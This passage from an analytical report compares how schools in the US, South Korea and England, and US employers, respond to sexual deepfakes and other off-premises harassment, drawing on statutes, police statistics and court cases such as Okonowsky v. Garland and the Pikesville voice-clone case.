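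Separation is therefore a good reason to remove a student from some classes, but not necessarily from school. An in-school suspension can keep him away from the student in the picture while he continues to learn. Sending him home also gives him unsupervised time with the phone he used to make the picture. If she would still be afraid to come to school while he is there, a transfer may be justified, and the school should then make sure he has somewhere to go.

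A sanction can also show students that the school takes the conduct seriously. Scholastic Upfront's *Should Schools Punish Off-Campus Cyberbullying* argues that students who believe their school will punish cyberbullying are less likely to do it, though that claim has the same cause-and-effect problem as Patchin's survey. Whether or not punishment deters cyberbullying, the Utah lawsuit suggests that a visible response matters to the victim. A school can send that signal with a prompt, moderate penalty. The New York results give no sign that a month's suspension would teach the offender more than a week's.

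### When detection is uncertain

None of the trials or suspension studies described here measured sexual deepfakes, so applying their results to images made with outside AI tools is a matter of judgement, especially when the school may never find out who made an image.

Patchin said in his lecture that cyberbullying always leaves evidence, but the Lafourche case showed that disappearing messages can make that evidence very hard to find. Victims also tend not to tell adults. In Patchin and Hinduja's first survey, 10 percent of those cyberbullied had told a parent and 5 percent a teacher. In their later surveys, the share who told an adult never exceeded 30 percent.

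Suppose 30 of every 100 victims tell the school, and it identifies the maker in half of those cases (the second figure is invented). Then 15 makers in 100 face any punishment. Doubling the length of suspensions would not change that number, but persuading twice as many victims to come forward would raise it to 30, if the school investigated just as well. Longer suspensions might even reduce the number, because a friend who would be glad to see the boy lose his phone for a week may not want to get him expelled.

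Bystanders could help more here than software, because students who were sent the picture know who sent it, and one of them may still have it. This is a good reason to try a programme like KiVa with older students, adding lessons about not forwarding such images and telling an adult quickly. If the law allows it, the school should promise not to punish students who report an unwanted picture for having received it.

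KiVa's procedure for individual cases would need more changes. A scripted meeting with the boy might work well for name-calling, but in a case involving a sexual image of a child, it could prompt him to delete evidence. Staff should report the image first and talk to him about empathy later.

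## South Korea and England, where the law extends school authority beyond the premises

Statutes in South Korea and England give schools authority over some conduct off the premises, while US courts decide case by case whether schools have it. South Korea's School Violence Prevention Act covers harm to a student wherever it happens and sends contested cases to a formal hearing. England's Education and Inspections Act 2006 lets head teachers regulate pupils' conduct away from school as far as is reasonable, and leaves most of the judgement to them.

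### What counts as school violence in Korea

South Korea's *Act on the Prevention of and Countermeasures Against Violence in Schools* (2017 text, translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute) defines school violence as any action against students "inside or outside of school premises" that injures them physically or mentally or damages their property. This definition depends on harm to a student, whereas US clauses on off-campus bullying usually require disruption to the school. The Korean definition would therefore cover the girl in the Saturday case even if Monday's lessons were not disrupted.

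How far the law reached outside school was once open to argument. *Scope of the Korean School Violence Prevention Law* favours a wide reading because violence also happens during outside activities and on the way to and from school. Both examples are closer to school life than what a boy does in his bedroom, but later amendments leave little doubt that the law covers online abuse. In 2023 legislators added cyberbullying to the definition of school violence and strengthened principals' emergency power to separate students (The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Education Committee Passes 'Jeong Sunshin Prevention Act'*). A further amendment names deepfakes as school violence and supports victims in getting them deleted. Its sponsor announced at the start of 2025 that the National Assembly had passed it (The Asia Business Daily's *Jung Junho*). KLRI's (2025) list of contents for the Act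 as amended in November 2025 includes a separate article on support for victims of cyber violence.

South Korea's definition of school violence protects only students. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a teacher falls under a separate law on teachers' rights, and a parody of the principal does not count as school violence. Korean committees therefore avoid many of the cases about mocking school officials that take up much time in US courts.

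### The committee and its nine measures

A Korean principal can close a minor case without a hearing, but only if the victim and the victim's parents agree. Otherwise the case goes to a deliberative committee at the district education office, where parents hold at least a third of the seats alongside teachers, lawyers, police officers and other specialists. Each school had its own committee until 2020. Districts can also hold joint hearings, so a committee can deal with a boy whose picture shows a girl from a different school.

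The committee chooses from nine measures:

1. a written apology;
2. a ban on contact, threats and retaliation;
3. service at school;
4. community service;
5. special education or psychological treatment;
6. suspension;
7. a change of class;
8. a transfer to another school;
9. expulsion.

It can combine several of them. It cannot expel primary or middle-school pupils, because their education is compulsory, so a 14-year-old faces a transfer at most.

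An education ministry guide tells committees to score each case on its seriousness, persistence and intent, and on how far the offender has shown remorse and made peace with the victim. A boy who sends one image would score low on persistence, and he can lower his total further by apologising. This rewards him for repairing the damage, but it also gives his parents a reason to press the victim's family for a settlement she may not want.

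### A record that universities can see

Schools enter the committee's measures on the student's school record. They can hold back entries for the first three measures if the student complies and does not reoffend. Entries for suspension, a change of class or a transfer can stay for four years after graduation. Universities have had to consider the record since the 2026 admissions round.

South Korea's leading universities penalise applicants for even the mildest disciplinary measure, 이 (2026) reported in *학폭 한 줄에 대학 갈린다…교실은 '법률전'* for the technology newspaper ETNews. Universities never see an apology that is kept off a student's record, but a recorded one can lead them to reject an applicant. University entrance matters so much in South Korea that this may frighten a 17-year-old more than a two-week suspension would, but it means much less to a 13-year-old, who is years away from applying.

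The threat also depends on how often committees go beyond the first three measures, which are the mildest. 이데일리's *“때려도 사과하면 끝?”…‘야차룰’ 등 학폭 10명 중 8명 경징계* (2026) gives ministry-level figures on what it calls new types of school violence, such as organised fights without rules or protective gear. Over three years, eight in ten measures in these cases were among those three. The figure is not specific to deepfakes, and committees may well treat a sexual image more severely. But a student who hears how other cases ended could reasonably expect to keep a clean record.

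### The 2024 deepfake wave

South Korea already had this system when sexual deepfakes became a national scandal. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a women's and family policy foundation in Gyeonggi Province, describes a case at Seoul National University that came to light in the first half of 2024, another at Inha University that August, and subsequent cases among groups of students in primary and secondary schools.

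The education ministry counted 434 reports from schools between January and 6 September 2024. They involved 617 victims, including 588 students and 27 teachers. Schools asked the police to investigate 350 of the reports, about four in five, and referred 184 for help deleting the material.

| Year | Offences in police statistics | Reports to police | Removal demands by the content regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
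| 2021 | 259 | 156 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 170 | 160 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 168 | 180 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 550 | 964 | 23,107 |

백 and 박 compiled these figures, which cover adults as well as students. The two police columns evidently measure different things, since offences outnumbered reports in 2021. Each removal demand covers one online item, so one victim can account for hundreds. All three series still rose sharply in 2024.

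South Korea's National Assembly changed the criminal law on sexual deepfakes between October and December 2024. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the maker meant to distribute the image, so a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate commits a crime even if they show it to nobody. The changes also raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing such images from five years to seven, made it a crime to possess or watch them, and allowed police to work undercover when the victim is an adult.

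Posting a woman's ordinary photograph beside a stranger's sex video, so that viewers take them for the same person, alters neither the photograph nor the video, and 백 and 박 say the deepfake offence does not cover it. A school committee could probably still act if the victim is a student, because its powers under the school Act depend on the harm done rather than the technique used.

South Korean ministries announced a wider package of measures against deepfakes on 6 November 2024, with harsher punishment, help with removal and more teaching on prevention (The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Intensifies Deepfake Crime Prevention... Conducts 'Student Awareness Survey'*). When the education ministry then asked students what would prevent sexual deepfakes, 85.5 percent chose education and 79.8 percent chose fast and certain punishment.

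### Police figures since the law changed

South Korean police caught 3,557 people for cyber sexual violence between November 2024 and October 2025, up from 2,406 a year earlier, according to 송 (2026) in *딥페이크 가해자 10명 중 6명이 '10대'…정부, AI윤리교육 만든다*. Deepfakes were the largest category, with 1,553 offences, and 송 reports that about six in ten deepfake offenders were teenagers. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, reports that teenagers made up nearly half of everyone caught, and that over 90 percent of the deepfake suspects were in their teens or twenties.

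Police began a new crackdown on 17 November 2025. In its first six months they caught 1,506 people (장, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, 2026), of whom 46.9 percent were teenagers (서울신문, *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반이 10대…해외 서버·SNS 유포망 집중 수사*, 2026). The figure of 1,506 is about 15 percent below half of the previous year's total. This could be an early sign of decline, but investigations take months, and a crackdown may produce more arrests in its second half.

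Other counts have gone up. Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports that 3,052 people aged 19 or younger reported digital sex crimes to the national support centre in 2025, the first total above 3,000 since the centre began collecting data in 2018. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the content regulator had more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos up for review by August 2026, more than in all of 2025. Videos up for review and removal demands are different measures, but the regulator's predecessor issued over 23,000 removal demands in 2024, so there may have been a dip in 2025. Korea also reorganised the regulator in autumn 2025, which could have left a backlog.

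Cases in schools have continued. In July 2026 police in southern Gyeonggi announced that eight boys at one middle school had made and shared deepfakes of ten girls there. Police referred the four boys who were 14 or older to prosecutors and the four younger boys to the juvenile court (서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026)).

### Why the figures cannot settle whether punishment deters

The rising totals do not show that tougher law failed. The 2024 wave came before the criminal amendments, so its size does not reflect their effect. The amendments then created new offences, so the same behaviour now produces more cases. For example, police figures can now include a boy who only watched a deepfake, which was not possible in 2023. Victims also had more reason to come forward once newspapers were covering the subject widely and police were visibly looking for offenders.

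South Korea surveys students nationally, so its figures do not depend on anyone filing a complaint. *학교폭력 경험률 2.9% 역대 최대…'야차룰' 신체폭력도 증가* (박, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, 2.9 percent of students from the fourth grade up said they had experienced school violence, up 0.4 points from the year before and the highest figure since the full survey began in 2013. Cyber violence fell from 7.8 to 7.0 percent of the incidents students described, but because the total rose, its frequency hardly changed and works out at roughly two students per thousand in both years. The researcher who ran the survey thought students and parents had become more sensitive to school violence, so the overall rise may partly reflect increased reporting, as in the US surveys.

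Korea also lacks a comparison group. The criminal law and the record rule changed for the whole country at once, so researchers cannot compare provinces as they compare US states. International schools hold no committees and fall outside most of the school Act, according to The Korea Times (2026), but they are few, expensive and subject to the same criminal law. We could learn little from them about how an ordinary middle school would fare without the Act.

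Wide authority and severe penalties have not been enough to end the problem in South Korea, though it is unclear whether there would have been many more cases without them. General research on deterrence suggests that certainty of detection matters more than severity of punishment, and the chance of detection is still limited. Police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms, and Jung reports that they got answers to about 58 percent. A student who uses a tool and a chat service based abroad therefore has some reason to think that nobody will identify him.

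Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime investigator in Seoul, told the forum Jung covered that many young suspects saw the images as entertainment among friends and did not realise they had committed a serious offence. If he is right, they never considered the threat of prison. But 백 and 박 conclude from the ministry's student survey that teenagers know sexual deepfakes are wrong and understand what victims suffer. Neither source is fully reliable, because suspects have a motive to plead ignorance and students know which survey answer is approved. 백 and 박 propose teaching students as bystanders rather than as future victims or offenders, much as KiVa does.

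### Hearings, lawyers and delay

The record rule has most clearly affected how families behave after an incident. 허 (2026) reports the education ministry's figures in *5만6000여건 학교 신체·사이버·성폭력, '교육'은 사라지고 '법적분쟁'만 증가했다*, published on the news site Pressian.

| School year | Reports of school violence | Committee hearings | Share settled by the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 44,444 | 15,653 | 64.8% |
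| 2022 | 57,981 | 21,565 | 62.8% |
| 2023 | 61,445 | 23,579 | 61.6% |
| 2024 | 58,502 | 27,835 | 52.4% |
| 2025 | 56,880 | 29,405 | 48.3% |

Hearings rose by 88 percent in four years and kept rising after reports began to fall. The share of cases that school heads settled dropped most steeply in 2024, when the government lengthened the time that serious measures stay on students' records. An increase in the seriousness of cases could also explain the change, and the office of the legislator who obtained the figures thinks it is part of the reason. Over the same four years, cyber violence rose from 3,020 to 4,984 cases and sexual violence from 2,505 to 4,665.

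The teachers 이 interviewed said that victims ask for a hearing because they want the measure on record, and that accused students hire lawyers to keep it off. One principal with twenty years' experience of these cases had heard people call school violence a "blue ocean", or untapped market, for lawyers. At selective private schools and international high schools, where competition for university places is fierce, hearings more than doubled in a year. One teacher said that friends who would once have made up now report each other straight away.

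The girl in a deepfake case may be right to refuse a friendly settlement, so an additional hearing is not always a bad outcome. The record rule, however, makes it riskier for the accused student to admit anything. An apology can help him before the committee, but it can also confirm the accusation in a later lawsuit, so a careful lawyer may advise him to say nothing.

Appeals can keep a victim waiting too. The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongnam Office of Education Calls for Improvement* describes criticism in 2023 that the Act protected victims poorly once an offender appealed. In the best-known case, the family of Chung Sun-sin, a former prosecutor, fought his son's transfer order through the courts, and the son went on to Seoul National University. Legislators responded that year by providing legal support for victims whose offenders sue, and the Act now has articles on suspending a measure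 during an appeal and on how long a trial may take.

Delay can still defeat the record rule, even without an appeal. In May 2025, high-school students allegedly raped a classmate in a music practice room in Anyang and filmed it. Police referred them to prosecutors, but the education authorities were so slow to hold a hearing that the students graduated with no entry on their records and enrolled at a national university, according to *“성폭행 영상 나왔는데도”…‘학폭 기록’없이 국립대 합격* (김, 2026). The Act clearly covered the practice room, but this did little to help the victim because the hearing came too late.

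Formal hearings also depend on written records. State auditors sampled committee cases in sought-after school districts of Seoul and found that over 90 percent had no counselling records on file, according to 서울신문's *학폭 기록 사라지고… 교사는 대입 반영 학생부 ‘복붙’* (2026). In some cases, committees did not recognise violence because the records were missing.

### Section 89(5) in England

English law leaves more of the decision to the school. Under section 89 of the *Education and Inspections Act 2006*, the head teacher sets the school's rules and penalties. The Act's explanatory notes (2006) describe the aim of the policy as promoting self-discipline and respect for others. Subsection (5) allows the rules and penalties to cover pupils who are neither on the premises nor in the charge of staff, "to such extent as is reasonable". Section 90, *Meaning of “disciplinary penalty”*, applies the same limit to individual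 punishments, so a school may penalise a pupil for conduct elsewhere only if it is reasonable for that school to regulate it.

The Act does not define "reasonable", but the Department for Education's behaviour guidance gives examples of outside conduct that a school may punish. These include misbehaviour on the journey to school, in uniform or online, where it threatens another pupil or could affect the running of the school. A fake nude of a classmate easily fits this description. Any penalty must be proportionate, taking account of the pupil's age and any disability or special educational needs.

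The power depends on what the pupil did rather than on who was harmed, so it can cover a deepfake of a teacher as well as one of a classmate. A head might also be tempted to use it to punish a harmless parody. English pupils have a right to free expression under the Human Rights Act 1998, but a head who asks only whether a penalty is reasonable may overlook that right.

The subsection gives heads a power, and guidance urges them to use it. Under 2011 advice to schools, which East Cambridgeshire District Council quotes in its summary of cyberbullying law, reported bullying outside school "should be investigated and acted on".

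### The welfare route for AI-made nudes

English schools handle a nude image of a pupil first as a child protection matter. The Key, a support service for school leaders and governors, lists *Keeping Children Safe in Education* among the documents a behaviour policy must take into account. Under this statutory guidance, the sharing of nudes between pupils may be child-on-child abuse, whether it happens in school, outside or online.

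The UK Council for Internet Safety, which brings together government, technology companies and charities, gives more detailed advice. Its guidance on shared nudes, revised in March 2024, covers AI-made images as well as real ones. A teacher who hears of a picture should tell the school's designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff responsible for child protection. Staff should not copy or forward the picture, and should normally avoid looking at it. 백 and 박 support this caution, listing staff viewing the images without good reason among the harms that Korean victims suffer at school after reporting.

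The safeguarding lead then meets the relevant staff, speaks to the children and decides whether to involve others. The school should go straight to the police or children's social care if an adult is involved, there are signs of blackmail or coercion, or a child is at immediate risk. It may handle less serious cases itself, and it should tell parents unless that would put a child in danger.

Making an indecent fake photograph of a child has been a crime in England since the 1990s, and children are criminally responsible from the age of ten, four years earlier than in Korea. But police can record the offence and note that a prosecution would not be in the public interest. This keeps many children out of court, although in rare cases the record can appear in a later background check for work with children.

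A school can discipline a pupil alongside the welfare response. The head can decide on the balance of probabilities what the pupil did, before the police finish investigating, and can suspend or permanently exclude him. Governors review longer suspensions and every permanent exclusion, and parents can take a permanent exclusion to an independent panel. Universities do not normally see a school's disciplinary record, so families have less reason to fight a short suspension.

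In the Saturday case, an English head could move the boy out of the girl's classes on Monday morning, call both families and decide on a penalty by the end of the week. A Korean principal can separate the two just as fast, but must wait for a committee to make the lasting decision. The committee gives an innocent boy a better chance to be heard by people who do not work at his school, and gives the girl a decision that the principal cannot suppress to protect the school's reputation.

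English schools act faster than Korean ones but less consistently. One head might exclude the boy and another might only talk to him about respect, and both could call their decision reasonable. England also has no equivalent of Korea's running totals of reports, hearings and measures, so it is even harder to tell whether section 89(5) has prevented anything. Korea's hearings are slow and expensive, but they leave a record of decisions that legislators, auditors and journalists can examine.

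## Okonowsky v. Garland and employees' conduct off duty

A private employer in the United States can usually dismiss someone for what they did at home more easily than a public school can suspend a student for it. The employer can also be liable if it fails to act. In *Okonowsky v. Garland* (2024), Judge Kim Wardlaw of the Ninth Circuit held that harassment posted away from work can still make a workplace hostile. The case concerned crude memes on a prison officer's personal Instagram page, not AI, but it is probably the most useful ruling so far for someone whose colleague makes a sexual deepfake of her.

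### The page at Lompoc

Lindsay Okonowsky was the psychologist for the segregation unit of a federal prison in Lompoc, California. She relied on the unit's guards to bring prisoners to her and to protect her if one attacked. Lieutenant Steven Hellman supervised the guards but not Okonowsky. The two had disagreed about how to manage difficult prisoners, and he resented her having an office in the unit.

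In January 2020 Hellman started an anonymous Instagram page about prison life. Instagram recommended it to Okonowsky on 16 February. By then the page had hundreds of posts, many of them sexist or racist, and more than a hundred of her colleagues followed it. In one post Hellman joked that the guards, all men, would "gang bang" her at a party she was planning at her home. She cancelled the party. Another post suggested shooting her and a prisoner.

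Okonowsky complained the next day. The safety manager, who followed the page, told her the posts were funny and that she should toughen up. The human resources manager, who knew that Hellman ran the page, also found them funny. The acting warden gave the inquiry to Hellman's own supervisor, who told her he saw no real problem. The supervisor took three weeks to refer the matter to internal affairs, explaining that he had been busy and "could not figure out how to print the memes", although he had got copies printed for a meeting with her in February.

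Hellman soon heard about Okonowsky's complaint and began mocking her for it. She worried that guards who laughed at her online would not help her in an emergency. A new warden arrived in April and set up a team, which concluded within three days that Hellman had harassed Okonowsky. The prison ordered him to stop or risk losing his job. He kept posting almost daily for at least three weeks, and the prison appears to have done nothing about it. He eventually took the page down for unknown reasons, and Okonowsky moved to a prison in Texas. Hellman still worked for the Bureau of Prisons in May 2024, according to The Intercept (2024).

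### Why effect mattered more than place

Okonowsky sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. An employee who claims that sexual harassment by a colleague created a hostile work environment has to show that:

- she experienced conduct of a sexual nature;
- she did not welcome it;
- it was severe or pervasive enough to alter her working conditions and create an abusive environment, both in her own view and in that of a reasonable person;
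- her employer knew or should have known about it and failed to take prompt, effective action.

For the third requirement, judges consider how often the conduct happened, how serious it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with her work. Frequent conduct can meet the requirement even if it is less serious, but a single incident has to be extremely serious.

The trial judge called the posts "unquestionably offensive and degrading", The Intercept reported, but ended the case without a trial. She considered only the five posts she thought were aimed at Okonowsky because of her sex. Nobody had sent them to Okonowsky or shown them to her at work, so the judge concluded that they had "occurred entirely outside of the workplace".

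The appeals court reversed that decision. Because there had been no trial, it had to assume that Okonowsky's account was true. Wardlaw thought it made little sense to treat a social media page about a workplace as being in one place, since colleagues could open, share or print the posts anywhere. A jury could also infer that some colleagues had used the page during their shifts. But the ruling did not depend on that, because even conduct that takes place wholly elsewhere is relevant "to the extent it affects the employee's working environment".

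In an earlier Ninth Circuit case, a client raped an employee away from her workplace, and her employer's reaction was enough to support a claim. At Lompoc, the managers' reactions were also part of the harm, because they signaled to Okonowsky that nobody would protect her. The trial judge had left out posts about women in general and posts meant to scare Okonowsky out of complaining, but Judge Wardlaw counted both.

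The prison had ordered Hellman to stop because his posts appeared to break its anti-harassment policy, and its conduct rules expressly covered staff off duty. This made it hard for the government to argue in court that the posts had nothing to do with work.

Wardlaw also considered whether the prison's response would discourage other harassers. The letter threatened Hellman with dismissal, but he ignored it for weeks without any apparent penalty, and even a severe threat does little to deter colleagues who can see that managers will not carry it out.

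An employee whose colleagues share a fake nude of her has less to prove than a student whose classmates do the same, so she may have a stronger claim. Under Title IX, the student has to prove that her school controlled the setting of the harassment and was deliberately indifferent to it. The employee only has to show that her employer was negligent.

### A lost verdict and a single Facebook post

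The appeal won Okonowsky only a trial, which she appears to have lost. *Lindsay Okownowsky vs. Merrick B. Garland*, an entry in Jurimatic's commercial verdict service, records that a jury decided the case on 17 January 2025. The jury found that she had experienced unwelcome sexual conduct, but that it was not severe or pervasive enough to create a hostile environment. Jurors gave no reasons, and another jury could have decided differently. Still, the verdict suggests that an employee who overcomes the objection that the conduct happened outside the workplace may lose because the conduct is not found severe or pervasive enough.

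In *LaPuebla v. Mullin* (July 2026), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial court that one Facebook post was not enough to support an employee's claim. Reynald LaPuebla, who worked for US Customs and Border Protection in Guam, had sued over crude comments on a colleague's post. The Ninth Circuit sent his case back in 2024 (*Reynald Lapuebla v. Alejandro Mayorkas*) so that the trial court could apply *Okonowsky*, and he lost again. The post had been online for a week at most before the agency ordered the colleague to delete it, and LaPuebla had no evidence that the photograph kept circulating. He relied on Wardlaw's remark that posts are "permanently and infinitely viewable". The judges replied that *Okonowsky* lets courts consider social media posts but does not make every post pervasive. Their decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

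### A deepfake of a colleague

Suppose a hospital technician, at home on his own phone, makes a sexual deepfake of a nurse from her staff photograph and sends it to five people on her ward. Under *Okonowsky*, it does not matter that he made it at home. The picture is plainly sexual and unwelcome, so the dispute would be about how severe the harassment was and how the hospital responded.

The hospital would cite *LaPuebla* and argue that the picture was a single incident. The nurse could answer that a realistic picture of her in a sexual act is much more degrading than crude comments, and that any of the five could still have it. Relying on the picture alone would be risky, though. Her case would be much stronger if colleagues looked at it on shift, made remarks to her, or left her alone with the technician after she complained.

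Once a manager knows, the hospital should act quickly. It could separate the two, order the five not to share the picture, and tell her what it is doing. Since she is an adult, the hospital can normally keep a copy as evidence, but a school should not keep a sexual image of a child. The Ninth Circuit expects some discipline but does not require dismissal in every case. If the technician were her supervisor, federal law would make it easier to hold the hospital responsible.

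If he showed nobody the picture and she never found out, she could not have felt that her workplace was hostile, so she would have no claim of this kind. The hospital might still dismiss him if it discovered the image, because it can act even when it has no duty to.

### The first workplace suits

The largest award for a fake nude at work came from a case that probably did not involve AI. In November 2018 Lillian Carranza, a captain in the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), learned that officers were sharing a photograph of a topless woman and saying it was her. She asked the police chief to tell staff that it was not her and that sharing it was misconduct. He refused, partly because he thought a message to 13,000 people would make them look for the picture.

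A jury awarded Carranza $4 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the award under state law in *Carranza v. City of Los Angeles*. Harassment is usually directed at the worker, as Roberts notes in *California Court Finds Indirect Sexual Harassment Unlawful* (2025), but Carranza testified that nobody had joked to her about the picture or made derogatory comments to her. The court held that it was enough for her to know second-hand that the picture was circulating widely.

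Accounts differ on what the picture was. The Los Angeles Times' *$4-million verdict for LAPD captain over fake nude photo shared by cops* (2022) describes a digitally altered face, while *Deepfakes in the Workplace*, by the lawyers Kelley and Asghar, calls the image AI-generated. The California Court of Appeal described a picture of another woman with similar features, and Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence and Workplace Harassment* notes that the ruling does not explicitly discuss deepfakes. The difference mattered little to Carranza because her colleagues believed the picture was of her, and for the same reason her case should help the target of a real deepfake.

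The chief reasonably worried about drawing attention to the picture, but he had other options. A watch commander at one station asked about 30 officers whether they had seen compromising photographs of women in the department. More than half raised their hands, and she told them this was no way to treat a colleague. Other commanders could have done the same without naming Carranza. The official investigation identified only 10 to 13 people who had seen the picture. One officer refused to hand over his personal phone, and the LAPD disciplined nobody because it could not identify who had distributed the image.

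Newer lawsuits do involve AI, but all still rest on allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether a deepfake made a workplace hostile. The best known is against the Washington State Patrol. Collin Overend Pearson, a gay trooper with about 19 years' service, sued on 19 December 2025, according to Johnson's *An AI deepfake was final straw for a Washington State Trooper*. KIRO 7 reports that he is also suing a sergeant and another trooper. He alleges that colleagues made and circulated an AI video of him kissing another uniformed trooper at a roadside, with a voice saying "this is SWAT training, no homo". According to Legal Reader, his lawyer told a newspaper that Pearson had filed a legal claim the year before, hoping to end the harassment, but that the harassment escalated.

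Pearson's claim should not fail merely because the video of two men kissing shows neither nudity nor a sexual act and so is not a sexual deepfake in the sense used here. Title VII and state law cover humiliation based on a protected trait, and Pearson alleges that the video was only the latest part of nearly two decades of discrimination.

A detective in Whatcom County, also in Washington, says that in April 2025 a male colleague shared an AI video with sexual content involving her and his own father, and that detectives and patrol officers received it. According to MyBellinghamNow, she also says the sheriff's office ignored her complaint and did not discipline him. If she can prove these claims, she will have evidence of both the effect at work and the employer's failure to act.

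Deepfakes of an employee can also come from strangers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Bree Smith Friedrichs, a former television meteorologist in Nashville, is suing her station, partly for allegedly failing to deal with anonymous sexual deepfakes of her and with scammers who used her likeness. Wardlaw wrote in 2024 that all federal appeals courts hold employers liable if they negligently fail to act on harassment by outsiders. In *Bivens v. Zep* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, disagreed, holding that an employer is liable for such harassment only if it intended the harassment or was substantially certain it would happen. That will make the part of Friedrichs's claim about outsiders difficult, although she also alleges sexism and retaliation inside the station.

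Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that deepfakes were not yet widespread at work, but they expected more cases. They also thought courts would look closely at how an employer responded once it knew about a deepfake.

### The withdrawn federal guidance

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had similarly warned employers in its April 2024 guidance that they could be liable for conduct on social media "when the conduct has consequences in the workplace", as JD Supra quotes it. The guidance also covered computer-generated intimate images.

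The commission withdrew the whole document on 22 January 2026, though the dispute was mostly about other parts of it. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas had struck down sections on transgender employees in May 2025. According to Michigan Public (2026), Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the only vote against withdrawal, said her colleagues could have removed the passages they disliked and were "throwing out the baby with the bathwater".

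Boyle (2026) explains in *Federal* that the withdrawal did not change federal, state or local harassment law. *Okonowsky* interprets Title VII itself, so it remains good law in the Ninth Circuit. Employers elsewhere have lost a clear official explanation of why a post made at home can matter, and some may wrongly conclude that such posts no longer matter.

### The Pikesville recording

An employer faces different difficulties when a fake makes an employee look like the offender. On 17 January 2024, a recording began to spread online of what sounded like Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, making racist and antisemitic remarks. An Instagram account with 261,000 followers posted it, according to *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025). Callers flooded the school, staff felt unsafe, and Eiswert received threats. The school system immediately removed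 him as principal.

Police interviewed Eiswert the same day. He denied making the remarks and said he believed the clip was made with AI and suspected Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. Eiswert had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. Police also said that Eiswert had begun investigating payments Darien made to his roommate, a coach, according to The Baltimore Banner.

Someone had emailed the recording to two teachers about half an hour before it appeared on social media, and police linked the email account to Darien. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he had also allegedly used the school system's network to reach OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat. A forensic specialist found traces of AI-generated content in the recording and concluded that someone had added background noise to make it more convincing. On 25 April, more than three months after the recording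 came out, police announced that they had "conclusive evidence" it was fake.

The strongest evidence came from Darien's phone, which police needed nine months to unlock. It showed that he had searched for voice cloning and paid for a subscription to a cloning website. He had uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office. A school system could not have discovered this itself, because the cloning site was an outside AI tool and the phone was his own.

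In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, a misdemeanour. He did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him. KVIA reported that prosecutors dropped charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness and asked for six months in jail, and that the judge gave him four.

Eiswert had sued Darien and the school system that January, alleging that the system had refused to correct the record and had been careless in checking Darien's background. Reporters at The Baltimore Banner found at least 29 false claims in Darien's job applications. Eiswert also complained that officials removed him even though experts had found the recording fake, according to American School & University's *Baltimore County (Maryland) district sued over fabricated AI recording* (2025). That criticism applies more to his later reassignment than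 to the first day, when no expert had yet examined the clip. The parties settled in autumn 2025 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the school system had acted wrongly. Eiswert now runs a middle school.

The officials faced a hard decision in January. If the recording had been real, Black and Jewish students would have had good reason not to want him in charge, and the threats were a reason to keep him away from the building whether it was real or not. But by the end of that day he had denied it, named a suspect and explained the motive, and the clip had come from an unknown sender. This should have stopped officials from treating the recording as genuine, even though it didn't prove the recording was fake.

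The school system probably made the fake recording more believable by removing Eiswert at once. It could have put him on paid leave and announced that nobody had yet verified the recording. Some parents would still have taken the leave as proof of guilt, but he would have kept his job while police investigated, and the school system would have had less to correct afterwards. The judge who sentenced Darien said that many people would always see Eiswert differently.

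In the Spone case, police made the opposite mistake by calling a video a deepfake without forensic evidence. Employers can avoid both errors by asking for the original file, finding out who sent it first, and hearing from the person shown before making a permanent decision. Recognising the voice is not enough to establish that a recording is real, because a good clone is built from recordings of the person's actual voice.

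### State laws on lawful conduct off duty

Several states limit employers' power to punish employees for what they do in their own time. Colorado's ban on dismissing people for lawful activity outside work is among the broadest, but it exempts restrictions that relate to the job or prevent a conflict of interest.

Colorado's protection covers only "lawful" activities. In *Coats v. Dish Network* (2015), Dish Network had dismissed Brandon Coats, a quadriplegic man who used medical marijuana at home, after he failed a drug test. Colorado allowed the drug but federal law did not, and the Colorado Supreme Court held that an activity is lawful only if it is legal under both. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime in many circumstances to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, so an employee who does that could hardly rely on Colorado's protection.

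New York's law is narrower. Outside work, it protects political activity, the use of legal products, and legal recreation such as sports, hobbies and watching films, but not activities that create a material conflict with the employer's business interests. In the 1990s a New York appeals court decided that dating a colleague was not recreation under this law, so judges may not protect an employee who makes fake nudes of a colleague.

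California's labour code also refers to lawful conduct away from work. In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance Corp.* (2003), a manager lost his job over a relationship with a subordinate, and a state appeals court held that the provision only lets employees enforce rights they already have. Separate sections of the code protect employees' political activity.

The hardest case under these laws is a deepfake that an employee makes of an adult colleague and never shares. Making one privately may not be a crime, depending on the state, so the employee could argue that it was lawful and had no effect at work. An employer in Colorado would probably reply that someone who does this cannot be trusted to work with that colleague. No court appears to have decided this question.

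### Complaints about work and public employees' speech

Employees have more protection when they complain together about their jobs. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not cover supervisors or public employees.

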